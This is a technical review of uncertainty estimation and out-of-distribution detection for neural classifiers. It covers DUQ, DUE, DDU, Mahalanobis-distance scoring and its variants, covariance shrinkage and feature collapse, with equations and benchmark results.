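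σ only sets the units in which the head measures distance, because doubling σ along with every W_c and every centroid leaves all the scores unchanged. Once the matrices and centroids are fixed, changing σ does not alter which inputs have the highest outlier scores. σ does matter during training, where, together with the initial weights and the learning rate, it determines how strongly each example is pulled toward its own class centroid and pushed away from the others.

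Accuracy cannot guide the choice of λ, since the penalty may reduce it. Tuning λ on the OOD test set would be cheating. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used two substitutes:

- For FashionMNIST, small grey images of clothing, they picked the λ that best separated the clothing from a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters.
- For CIFAR-10, they picked the λ whose scores best separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images. This needs no outside data, though van Amersfoort found it generally a little worse than using a third dataset.

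### Two moons

The toy problem, known as two moons, has two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in the plane. With λ = 1, DUQ's uncertainty was low on the crescents and high everywhere else, including the gap between them. A deep ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. The problem is so simple that the networks in the ensemble all learned nearly the same function, so their predictions hardly differed.

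Without the penalty, DUQ was also certain in some regions far from the data, and the one-sided version was no better. A reversible feature extractor, which cannot map two inputs to the same features, worked well without a penalty. But reversible networks need a lot of memory on images, and van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from them on larger datasets.

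The evidence from two moons is a set of pictures, each with its own normalised colour scale. They show where a method is more or less certain, but not its absolute level of certainty. Gaussian processes, which are older models that work well on small, low-dimensional problems, can produce the same ideal picture.

### Clothing against digits

The FashionMNIST experiment trained a network with three convolutional layers on images of clothing, then tested whether its scores could separate clothing from MNIST digits. Batch normalisation used averages from the training set, because normalising a batch containing only digits with its own averages would have made the test artificially easy.

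Without the penalty, DUQ matched the accuracy of an ordinary softmax network, at 92.4%. The table gives the results for each penalty weight, averaged over five runs.

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
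| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

A single softmax network had an AUROC of 0.843 on MNIST, so almost all of DUQ's improvement came from the distance-based head and its loss. The best penalty added 0.007, about the size of the standard error, and stronger penalties made detection worse than no penalty. The third dataset, NotMNIST, was also little help in choosing the penalty weight λ, because it gave the same AUROC for λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the best and worst settings on MNIST.

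An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.861, well below DUQ. A method based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves, did better than both, at 0.994, but such models take more computation to train. DUQ also beat the ensemble in a more practical test on a mixture of clothing and digits, in which each method rejected its most uncertain inputs and classified the rest, with every accepted digit counted as an error. The ensemble did worse on this test even though it was more accurate on clothing, at 93.6%.

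### Photographs against house numbers

For CIFAR-10, the feature extractor was a lightly modified ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) trained for 75 epochs with random flips and crops. The out-of-distribution images were house numbers from SVHN.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, one network | 94.1% | 0.906 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| DUQ, λ = 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 |
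| Ensemble of 5 | 95.2% | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, DUQ was worse at detecting house numbers than an ordinary softmax network, and its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 0.032. With the penalty, it was almost as good as five networks, but its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Most CIFAR-10 images then had a highest score close to 1, while the scores of the house numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many house numbers still scored high.

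Van Amersfoort suggests that CIFAR-10 classes vary more internally than clothing classes, and that this makes the network more likely to map very different images to the same centroid. The two experiments fit that explanation but do not test it. They show that a distance-based head can be worse than a linear one when nothing constrains the features.

DUQ's advantage over softmax shrank with a stronger feature extractor. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a Wide ResNet, a network with more channels per layer. DUQ had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax (0.940 compared with 0.932) but lower accuracy (94.9% compared with 96.2%). The difference in AUROC is about one standard error of the softmax result. An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.967.

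### The cost of DUQ

The gradient penalty makes training slow, because each training step has to calculate how the scores depend on the pixels and then how that dependence changes with every weight. On the same graphics card, an epoch of CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds for the softmax network, 103 seconds for DUQ and 105 seconds for all five networks of the ensemble together. After training, the penalty is no longer needed, and DUQ runs about four times as fast as the ensemble and only about 25% slower than a single softmax network.

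Training can also fail. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 could not reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Training worked when spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, replaced the penalty, but the length scale σ, the centroids' momentum γ and the learning rate still had to be carefully balanced against each other. This makes sense, since σ only sets the units of distance.

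The class matrices may be a bigger obstacle on large problems. A linear head has one weight per feature and class, while DUQ has n. *probly* fixes n at 512, together with σ = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.5. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the matrices would hold

1,000 × 512 × 2,048 ≈ 1.05 billion weights

A linear head needs about 2 million weights, and an entire ResNet-50 has about 26 million. In single precision, the class-specific matrices take up 4.2 GB, or 12.6 GB with the gradients and momentum that training usually stores. One matrix shared by all the classes would need only about a million weights, but would lose the class-specific weighting that van Amersfoort found useful. This problem did not arise in the original experiments because, with ten classes and 512 features, the matrices hold only 2.6 million weights.

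### Simpler successors

Van Amersfoort also helped to develop two replacements. In the 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues described DUQ's gradient penalty as hard to optimise and slow to compute. Their method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also replaces the kernel scores with a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In the Wide ResNet comparison, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958 and took only about 3% longer to train than softmax.

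DUE also handles regression, where the output is a number. DUQ cannot, because it needs classes to compute its centroids. In one test, models predicted how much individuals would benefit from a treatment, and the 10% of cases with the most uncertain predictions were referred to an expert. On the remaining cases, DUE's typical error was 0.48, compared with 0.76 for an ensemble of five networks. With random referrals, the errors were 0.91 for DUE and 1.14 for the ensemble, so DUE's uncertainty estimates identified many of the cases it would have predicted poorly.

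The other replacement drops DUQ's special head. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps an ordinary softmax head, constrains the features with spectral normalisation and residual connections, and fits a Gaussian to each class's features after training. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the outliers, this method, known as DDU, had an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 93.7% for DUQ and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. DDU differs from DUQ in both the feature constraint and the outlier score, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to DUQ's lower result. It does show that good detection does not require training with kernel scores.

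Van Amersfoort therefore advises trying DDU before DUQ. The thesis describes DUQ's many changes to the training procedure as cumbersome and lists slow training as another drawback. It gives two remaining reasons to consider DUQ. DUQ works with any architecture, whereas DDU relies on residual connections, and it can give a class several centroids. The second reason is weak, since the thesis also reports no measurable benefit from extra centroids.

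*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes these methods as attractive mainly when a system must respond quickly. It warns that a single deterministic network cannot represent several competing explanations of the same data, and cites work showing that such uncertainty estimates depend heavily on architecture and training choices.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

DUQ is now used mostly as a baseline, sometimes in simplified form. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) combines several anomaly detectors and compares them with a head that keeps DUQ's kernel scores and running-average centroids but measures distance directly from the feature vector. This removes the class matrices and their overhead. The feature extractor is the first three layers of a small fully connected network.

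Khanna and colleagues tried to extend DUQ's use of kernel units beyond the last layer. They argue that the ordinary layers beneath DUQ's head are prone to feature collapse and that its centroid updates are heuristic. Their network stacks several layers of kernel units and trains all the centres and widths by gradient descent. The final layer has one kernel score per class and the same kind of binary loss as DUQ.

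Stacking these layers introduces a new source of overconfidence. An input far from every centre in one layer has kernel scores near zero, so the next layer receives a vector of near-zero values. Khanna and colleagues found that training places centres near all the classes but one, so inputs from the remaining class also score near zero. A centre at zero in a later layer then recognises that class. The network classifies the training data correctly, but it also confidently assigns every distant input to the left-out class.

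Their remedy carries a factor from layer to layer that records how well the input has matched so far:

D_ℓ = max_c s_c × min(1.05 D_{ℓ−1}, 1)

Here s_c is the score of centre c in layer ℓ, and D starts at 1. Each layer multiplies its scores by min(1.05 D_{ℓ−1}, 1). If the best score in the first layer is 0.01, the second layer multiplies all its scores by 0.0105, so even a centre placed exactly at zero contributes almost nothing. During training, one centre in each layer then became so wide that every input matched it, which defeated this measure too. Khanna and colleagues therefore scaled down the scores of wide centres.

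On a toy problem with four crescents, the corrected network was confident only near the data. When used as a head on features from CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, it clearly separated CIFAR-10 from similar photographs and from images of textures. Overall, it was competitive with common detectors, but it could still fail because of feature collapse in CLIP.

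## How does Mahalanobis scoring add a distance measure to a trained classifier?

Mahalanobis scoring adds an outlier score to a classifier without retraining it. It fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. The original head can still predict the class.

Mahalanobis scoring often detects outliers better than softmax confidence, but its results vary widely between networks and kinds of outlier. Later variants fix particular failures, but two of the best known ignore distance in some directions.

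### Fitting Gaussians to the features

The underlying model is Gaussian discriminant analysis, in which each class has its own mean μ_c but all classes share one covariance Σ. After computing the class means, the user estimates Σ by averaging (φ − μ_y)(φ − μ_y)ᵀ over all training examples, where μ_y is the mean of the example's own class.

Under this model, the log density of class c at φ is

log p(φ | c) = −½M_c² − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π

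where D is the number of features and M_c² = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The last two terms are the same for every class and every input. The smallest M_c² therefore picks out the class with the highest density, and its size serves as the outlier score. Converting the densities to class probabilities would cancel the part that grows with distance, so a detector has to use M_c² itself.

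The effect of Σ⁻¹ is easiest to see along the principal directions of the covariance, in which the features are uncorrelated. There the distance becomes a sum with one term per direction:

M² = l_1²/λ_1 + l_2²/λ_2 + … + l_D²/λ_D

where l_d is the input's deviation from the mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of the training data in that direction.

For example, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 along the first axis and a variance of 0.25 along the second. The point (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance M² of 16/4 = 4, and the point (0, 2) has one of 4/0.25 = 16. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations away, while the first is two. If the class is Gaussian with two features, the share of it that lies further out than M² is exp(−M²/2), which is 13.5% for the first point and 0.03% for the second.

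Adding a class using the same statistics takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, then mix that covariance into the shared one with a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes. In their tests, this method beat both a Euclidean nearest-mean classifier and a retrained softmax layer by a clear margin as the number of new classes grew.

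### What an ordinary distance looks like

With hundreds of features, almost no inputs lie close to their class mean, contrary to two-dimensional intuition. If a feature vector comes from a class's Gaussian, M² is the sum of D squared independent standard normal variables, so it has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). With 512 features, ordinary inputs have squared distances of about 512, with a standard deviation of 32.

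An input exactly at a centroid has M² = 0, the best possible score, but this is 16 standard deviations below the average M² for members of the class. Real members almost never match the class average in all 512 directions at once. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that almost no data falls there. For a Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) places the typical samples in a thin shell of radius σ√D. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) notes that this shell moves away from the mean as D grows.

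A detector that rejects only large distances will accept the atypical input at the centroid. A two-sided rule based on |M² − D| would reject it, but D is the right reference value only if the features are close to Gaussian.

By the same arithmetic, the score can miss small anomalies. An input that is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the other 511 gains about 25 in squared distance, which is less than one standard deviation of the squared distance for ordinary inputs.

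### The detector of Lee and colleagues

The full method of Lee and colleagues uses several layers of the network and adjusts the input before scoring it:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average each channel over the image to get a feature vector. Compute class means and a shared covariance for that layer from the training data.
2. For a new input x, find the nearest class in that layer and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance: x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓM²(x)).
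3. Compute the distance again for x̂. This gives one score per layer.
4. Combine the scores in a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression that separates ordinary inputs from outliers.

The shift is the reverse of an adversarial attack, since it makes the input look more ordinary. The shift helps if ordinary inputs move toward their class more than outliers do.

Lee and colleagues tested each component of the method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the outliers. They compared the method with ODIN, an earlier detector that perturbs the input in a similar way but uses softmax confidence at a raised temperature. The middle column of the table gives the share of house-number images that a threshold rejects when it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

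| Score | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With input shift | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With all layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance alone beat softmax confidence but not ODIN. Most of the improvement came from the two additions, both of which have settings to choose.

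Lee and colleagues also used the detector on adversarial examples. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the classifier, with an AUROC of 95.8%. The best earlier detector reached 82.2%. When they fitted the detector only to examples from the simple fast gradient sign method, the AUROC was still 93.9% on Carlini–Wagner, but it fell from 91.6% to 78.1% on another attack, DeepFool. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

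### The objection to tuning on outliers

For the results in the table, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images of house numbers, so they tuned the detector on the same kind of outliers they tested it on. In practice, users rarely know what the outliers will look like, a point that *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) makes about detector tuning in general.

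Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial images in place of real outliers. On house numbers, the AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 98.4% to 84.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They remark that their detector, tuned this way, outperforms an ODIN tuned on real outliers, which is true in most of their tests but not for this CIFAR-100 network, on which ODIN reached 93.9%. The 2026 paper on tuning points out that someone still has to decide how to generate the simulated outliers, for instance how strong to make the adversarial change.

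Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, give the strongest evidence against tuning on known outliers. They tuned the detector on one outlier dataset and tested it on others. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it reached 98.2% on both TinyImageNet and LSUN (photographs of rooms and other scenes) when they tuned it on the same dataset they tested it on. When they tuned it on house numbers, it reached 58.4% on TinyImageNet and 43.4% on LSUN, the latter worse than chance. When they tuned it on TinyImageNet instead, it reached 98.4% on LSUN and 90.9% on house numbers. For networks trained on house numbers, which differ greatly from all the outliers tested, tuning on a different outlier dataset from the test one did almost no harm.

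### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the plain Mahalanobis distance works, since its assumption that all classes share a covariance is implausible. A linear head compares a feature vector with each class's weights by dot product. This tends to spread each class outward from the origin in its own direction, so no single covariance fits all the classes.

They split the 512 principal directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's features into the nine with the most variance and the other 503. A logistic regression on the first nine classified images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy fell to 20.5%. For detecting house numbers, the pattern was the opposite:

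| Score | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, 9 highest-variance directions | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 directions | 94.1% |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.3% |
| One Gaussian for all classes | 93.9% |

House numbers varied more than CIFAR-10 images even in directions where the training data hardly varied. The Mahalanobis distance gives deviations in those directions more weight. If the variance in a direction is 0.01, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score. The Euclidean distance weights deviations equally in all directions.

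The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, without class labels, did just as well as one Gaussian per class. Lee and colleagues had derived their score from a classifier, but its success on these outliers seems to have little to do with classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance use different information, and found that combining them usually improved detection.

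These results apply to outliers that look very different from the training images, but they can reverse for outliers that closely resemble those images.

### Subtracting a background Gaussian

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with different classes, as the outliers. The outliers had clearly larger distances than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions of greatest variance, but about the same distances in the remaining directions, which added a lot of noise to the total. The label-free Gaussian that had worked well on house numbers had an AUROC of only 52.9% here.

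Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance under that label-free Gaussian:

R_k = M_k² − M_0²

where M_0² uses the mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0 of all the training features together. The outlier score is the smallest R_k. Directions that look the same in every class contribute equally to both terms and drop out.

Ren and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data. Two classes had means of −1 and +1 in the first of 1,024 features, the outliers had means of −3 and +3, and every feature had a standard deviation of 0.25. The outliers are centered 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to M². But the difference between the scores of an outlier and an ordinary point has a standard deviation of about 66, so the expected AUROC is 83%. The simulation gave 83.1% for the ordinary distance and 100% for the relative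 distance.

The improvement on real data was smaller. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained from scratch. In the genomics test, the network classified short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, and the outliers came from 60 other classes.

| Training data and outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
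| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance clearly beat the plain distance, but it beat softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. It was also more stable than the plain distance during training. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the genomics network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. Over the same period, the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, while the relative distance improved.

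The benefit of the relative distance depends on the features. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance detected CIFAR-10 images better than the relative one (94.4% versus 93.1%). Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help distinguish classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to remove.

### What the subtraction gives up

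The relative score can be completely insensitive to distance in some directions. The covariance of all the training features is Σ_0 = Σ + B, where B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. As *Optimal Projections for Gaussian Discriminants* (2020) notes, K class means lie in a subspace of K − 1 dimensions, so B adds variance in at most K − 1 directions. If we rescale the features so that Σ is the identity matrix, then in every direction perpendicular to that subspace, Σ_0 also has a variance of 1 and all the means have the same coordinate. M_k² and M_0² therefore contain the same term for that direction, and it cancels in the relative score.

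With 512 features and ten classes, an input can move any distance in at least 503 independent directions without changing its relative score. In a two-feature example, two equally common classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall variances are 2 and 1. A point at (1, t) has M² = t² and M_0² = ½ + t², so it scores −½ however large t is. The score eventually rises in the direction that separates the classes. A point at (3, 0) still scores −½, the same as the class centroid at (1, 0), but a point at (10, 0) scores 31.

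Tests by Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++* fit this account. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The relative distance wrongly accepted 64.6% of outliers similar to ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for the plain distance. On more distant outliers, the relative distance did much worse than the plain distance, accepting 61.2% instead of 32.2%. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 1,000 class means leave at least 1,049 directions uncovered. A transformer with 768 features may have no such directions, and for most of the transformers they tested, the difference on distant outliers was much smaller.

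### Fixing the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein traced another failure to the length of the feature vector. If a class's features were Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, their lengths would cluster tightly around √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²), where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. But in SwinV2-B, an accurate image transformer, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were outliers.

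They confirmed this by rescaling the feature vectors of outliers without changing their direction. The detector caught every outlier when the vectors were twice their original length, but accepted all of them at half the length and at zero length. Blank or single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept images that should be easy to reject.

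Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector φ by its length ‖φ‖, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five outlier datasets. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, so lower is better. NINCO, one of the five datasets, has been cleaned to remove images that show ImageNet classes.

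| Score | All five datasets | NINCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative, with normalised features | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Normalising improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. For SwinV2-B, it reduced the share of outliers accepted from 41.6% to 26.7%. On 17 simple noise tests, the plain distance failed 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP-based transformer, while Mahalanobis++ passed them all.

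Two of the three exceptions were transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation called augreg. Their feature lengths already varied little, and normalising made detection slightly worse, for instance raising the share of accepted outliers from 25.7% to 28.3%. Fine-tuning the same kind of checkpoint differently produced a more accurate classifier whose feature lengths varied widely, and normalising improved its detection. A user therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the plain distance will work.

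Mahalanobis++ can't use the length of a feature vector to detect outliers, because it rescales every vector to length 1, and the same is true of any head that does this. The score also has a fixed maximum. A normalised feature vector and a mean of such vectors are at most 2 apart, so M² can't exceed 4/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. As an input to a ReLU network moves outward along a ray, the plain Mahalanobis distance generally grows without limit, but the Mahalanobis++ score levels off at a value that depends only on the feature vector's final direction, which may be typical of the training data.

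A compromise is to keep part of the length. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide the feature vector φ by ‖φ‖^β, so a vector of length 100 has length 10 when β = 0.5. Distances can still grow without limit for any β below 1. They choose β from ordinary data alone and report that this typically beats fixed normalisation. However, across many pretrained networks, they found that Mahalanobis detection was not universally reliable and that its performance could shift substantially with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. *MahaVar* (2026) keeps the normalisation and also uses the variance of an input's distances to the different class means.

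### Estimating the covariance from few examples

All these scores need an invertible covariance matrix. With N training examples and K class means, the estimated Σ has variance in at most N − K directions. If the feature dimension D is larger than N − K, the variance is zero in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the estimate is already unstable when D is a noticeable fraction of N.

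Suppose a model has 768 features and 150 classes with ten examples each, so N = 1,500. The covariance is invertible, but for Gaussian features its inverse is on average N/(N − K − D − 1) ≈ 2.6 times too large. The training examples have an average squared distance of exactly 768 from their own class means, while new examples of the same classes would average about 2,200. A threshold set on the training examples would reject nearly all the new ones, so the threshold should come from held-out data.

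The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

Σ_ρ = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ (tr Σ / D) I

Ledoit and Wolf's method gives a formula for the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, ρ = 0.2 changes the variances to 3.625 and 0.625. The point (4, 0) then scores 4.4 and (0, 2) scores 6.4, compared with 4 and 16 before. Above ρ = 0.32, (4, 0) scores higher than (0, 2). At ρ = 1, the score is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance. Adding a large constant to the diagonal of Σ has the same effect, as *COMBOOD* (2026) notes.

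*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested shrinkage on chatbot requests, where the outliers are requests the chatbot wasn't built to handle. With five examples per class, shrinkage and similar corrections beat the uncorrected estimate on all the datasets. On CLINC150, with 150 classes and ten examples per class (the sizes used in the calculation above), the uncorrected estimate was competitive. Detection also became harder as the number of classes grew, because an outlier was more likely to land near some centroid. Going from 3 to 20 classes reduced the distance from an outlier to its nearest centroid by 20%.

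Shrinkage has the largest effect on the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. *ReMaD* (2026) drops those directions because inverting the covariance magnifies their noise. That should work for outliers like those Ren and colleagues studied, which stood out in the high-variance directions, but it could discard the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers.

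A shared covariance can also be wrong because the classes differ in shape. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, showed that the relative Mahalanobis distance is closely related to a Bayesian mixture model. They generalised the model with hierarchical priors, which let classes share statistical information without forcing them to be identical. The gains were largest when the classes had different covariances and few examples each.

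### Density for unfamiliar inputs, entropy for ambiguous ones

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, gives every class its own covariance Σ_c. Its outlier score is low total density:

q(φ) = Σ_c β_c N(φ; μ_c, Σ_c)

where the sum runs over the classes, β_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is the Gaussian density. The entropy of the softmax probabilities measures ambiguity. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the user should ignore the softmax probabilities. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the input clearly belongs to one class or could belong to several.

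Entropy alone can't identify both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, then showed them images of clothing. The entropy was reliably high for ambiguous digits but ranged from low to high for clothing. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs by the disagreement among its members. If its averaged predictions have the same entropy for two inputs, the members must be more certain, on average, about the input they disagree on more. A single member may therefore be most confident about the inputs that the ensemble identifies as least familiar.

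The Gaussians that best fit the density are generally not the ones that best fit the class probabilities, so the same Gaussians can't model both well. In a synthetic example with 4% of the labels wrong, the Gaussian model made a fully confident prediction for a point whose label was ambiguous.

DDU constrains the feature extractor during training, but it needs no outliers for tuning, no input shift and no combination of layers. The table compares its AUROCs with those of an ordinary softmax network and an ensemble. The CIFAR rows use a Wide ResNet and an ensemble of five, and the ImageNet row uses a ResNet-50 and an ensemble of three. For the ensembles, the table shows the better of two uncertainty measures.

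| Training data and outliers | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 50.7% | 59.4% | 55.5% |

DDU roughly matched the ensembles with a single network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same as the softmax network's. The ImageNet result is better than the alternatives but still poor, since 50% is chance.

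Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped most in active learning, where the model chooses which examples a person should label next. The model should choose unfamiliar images, because it learns nothing from labels for images that are too ambiguous to classify. Mukhoti and colleagues let models choose from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while a network that chose by softmax entropy never got much above 50%.

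DDU is also faster than an ensemble. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which used it to label every pixel of an image, measured about 263 milliseconds per run for DDU and 876 for an ensemble. Users have to check which of DDU's two measures their software uses. In *probly*, the default rule for withholding uncertain predictions uses only the softmax entropy, not the density.

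Estimating a separate covariance for each class takes far more data than estimating a shared one. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, so without some correction no class's covariance would be invertible. Müller and Hein write that attempts to add such mixtures to finished ImageNet networks, without changing the training, have not yet succeeded.

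How well the method works also depends on the feature extractor. When Mukhoti and colleagues ran the same ImageNet test with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, DDU's AUROC was 51.7%, barely above chance. An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks reached 56.6%.

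## When do the features hide an unfamiliar input from the head?

A distance-based head receives only the feature vector φ(x). If the feature extractor maps an unfamiliar input near a centroid, the input scores as well as an ordinary one, and no other head can recover the difference. Training a network to classify does little to prevent this, and some training objectives reward it. The usual remedy is to constrain the feature extractor so that inputs far apart stay far apart in feature space. However, the mathematical guarantee behind this remedy fails for nearly all practical image networks, and test results differ on how much the constraint helps.

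### A unit that switches off

Take a network with one input and one feature,

φ(x) = ReLU(2 − x)

and suppose that one class lies at x = 2 and the other at x = 0. Their centroids are φ = 0 and φ = 2. The input x = 1,000 is 998 units from the nearest training example, but 2 − x is negative there, so φ(1,000) = 0. This is exactly the centroid of the class at x = 2, so the input gets a kernel score of 1, the best possible. In the other direction the head works as intended: x = −1,000 gives φ = 1,002, and both kernel scores are practically zero.

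A linear head does no better, because the features at x = 1,000 and x = 2 are identical. Softmax over squared distances gives both inputs a confidence of 0.982. Because the logits are constant beyond x = 2, the overconfidence theorem doesn't apply, and the confidence stays at 0.982 rather than approaching 1.

Training can produce such units because a unit that responds to one class and stays at zero for the other is enough to separate the two. The network then recognises the second class by the lack of a response, so any other input that fails to activate the unit also looks like a member of that class.

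### When scores fall along a ray

In a ReLU network, the features along a ray eventually follow α·Ax + c, where A and c are fixed. By the triangle inequality, the distance to centroid μ_k is then at least

α‖Ax‖ − ‖c − μ_k‖

If Ax isn't zero, the distance to every centroid grows without limit and all the kernel scores fall to zero. If Ax is zero, the features stop at c and the scores stop changing. In general, scores decay to zero along a ray only if the features keep moving away from every centroid. DUQ first multiplies the features by a class matrix W_c, so W_c Ax must also be nonzero for every class.

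This condition concerns only the limit as α grows. Suppose the features along some ray follow φ = α − 50, with centroids at +1 and −1. The scores eventually fall to zero, but at α = 51 the features coincide exactly with a centroid.

Layer normalisation can break the condition even when the activations keep growing. For example, it turns both (3, 1) and (3000, 1000) into (1, −1), because it gives every activation vector the same mean and spread. As α grows, the constant c becomes negligible, and the normalised features settle at a point that depends only on the direction of Ax. The scores then level off, at a high value if that point is near a centroid. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect after training, because it then uses stored averages to apply a fixed rescaling to each channel.

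### Why training rewards feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated it with two Gaussian classes in the plane and a grid of unrelated points around them. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line, and one marked point from an empty area ended up on top of a class.

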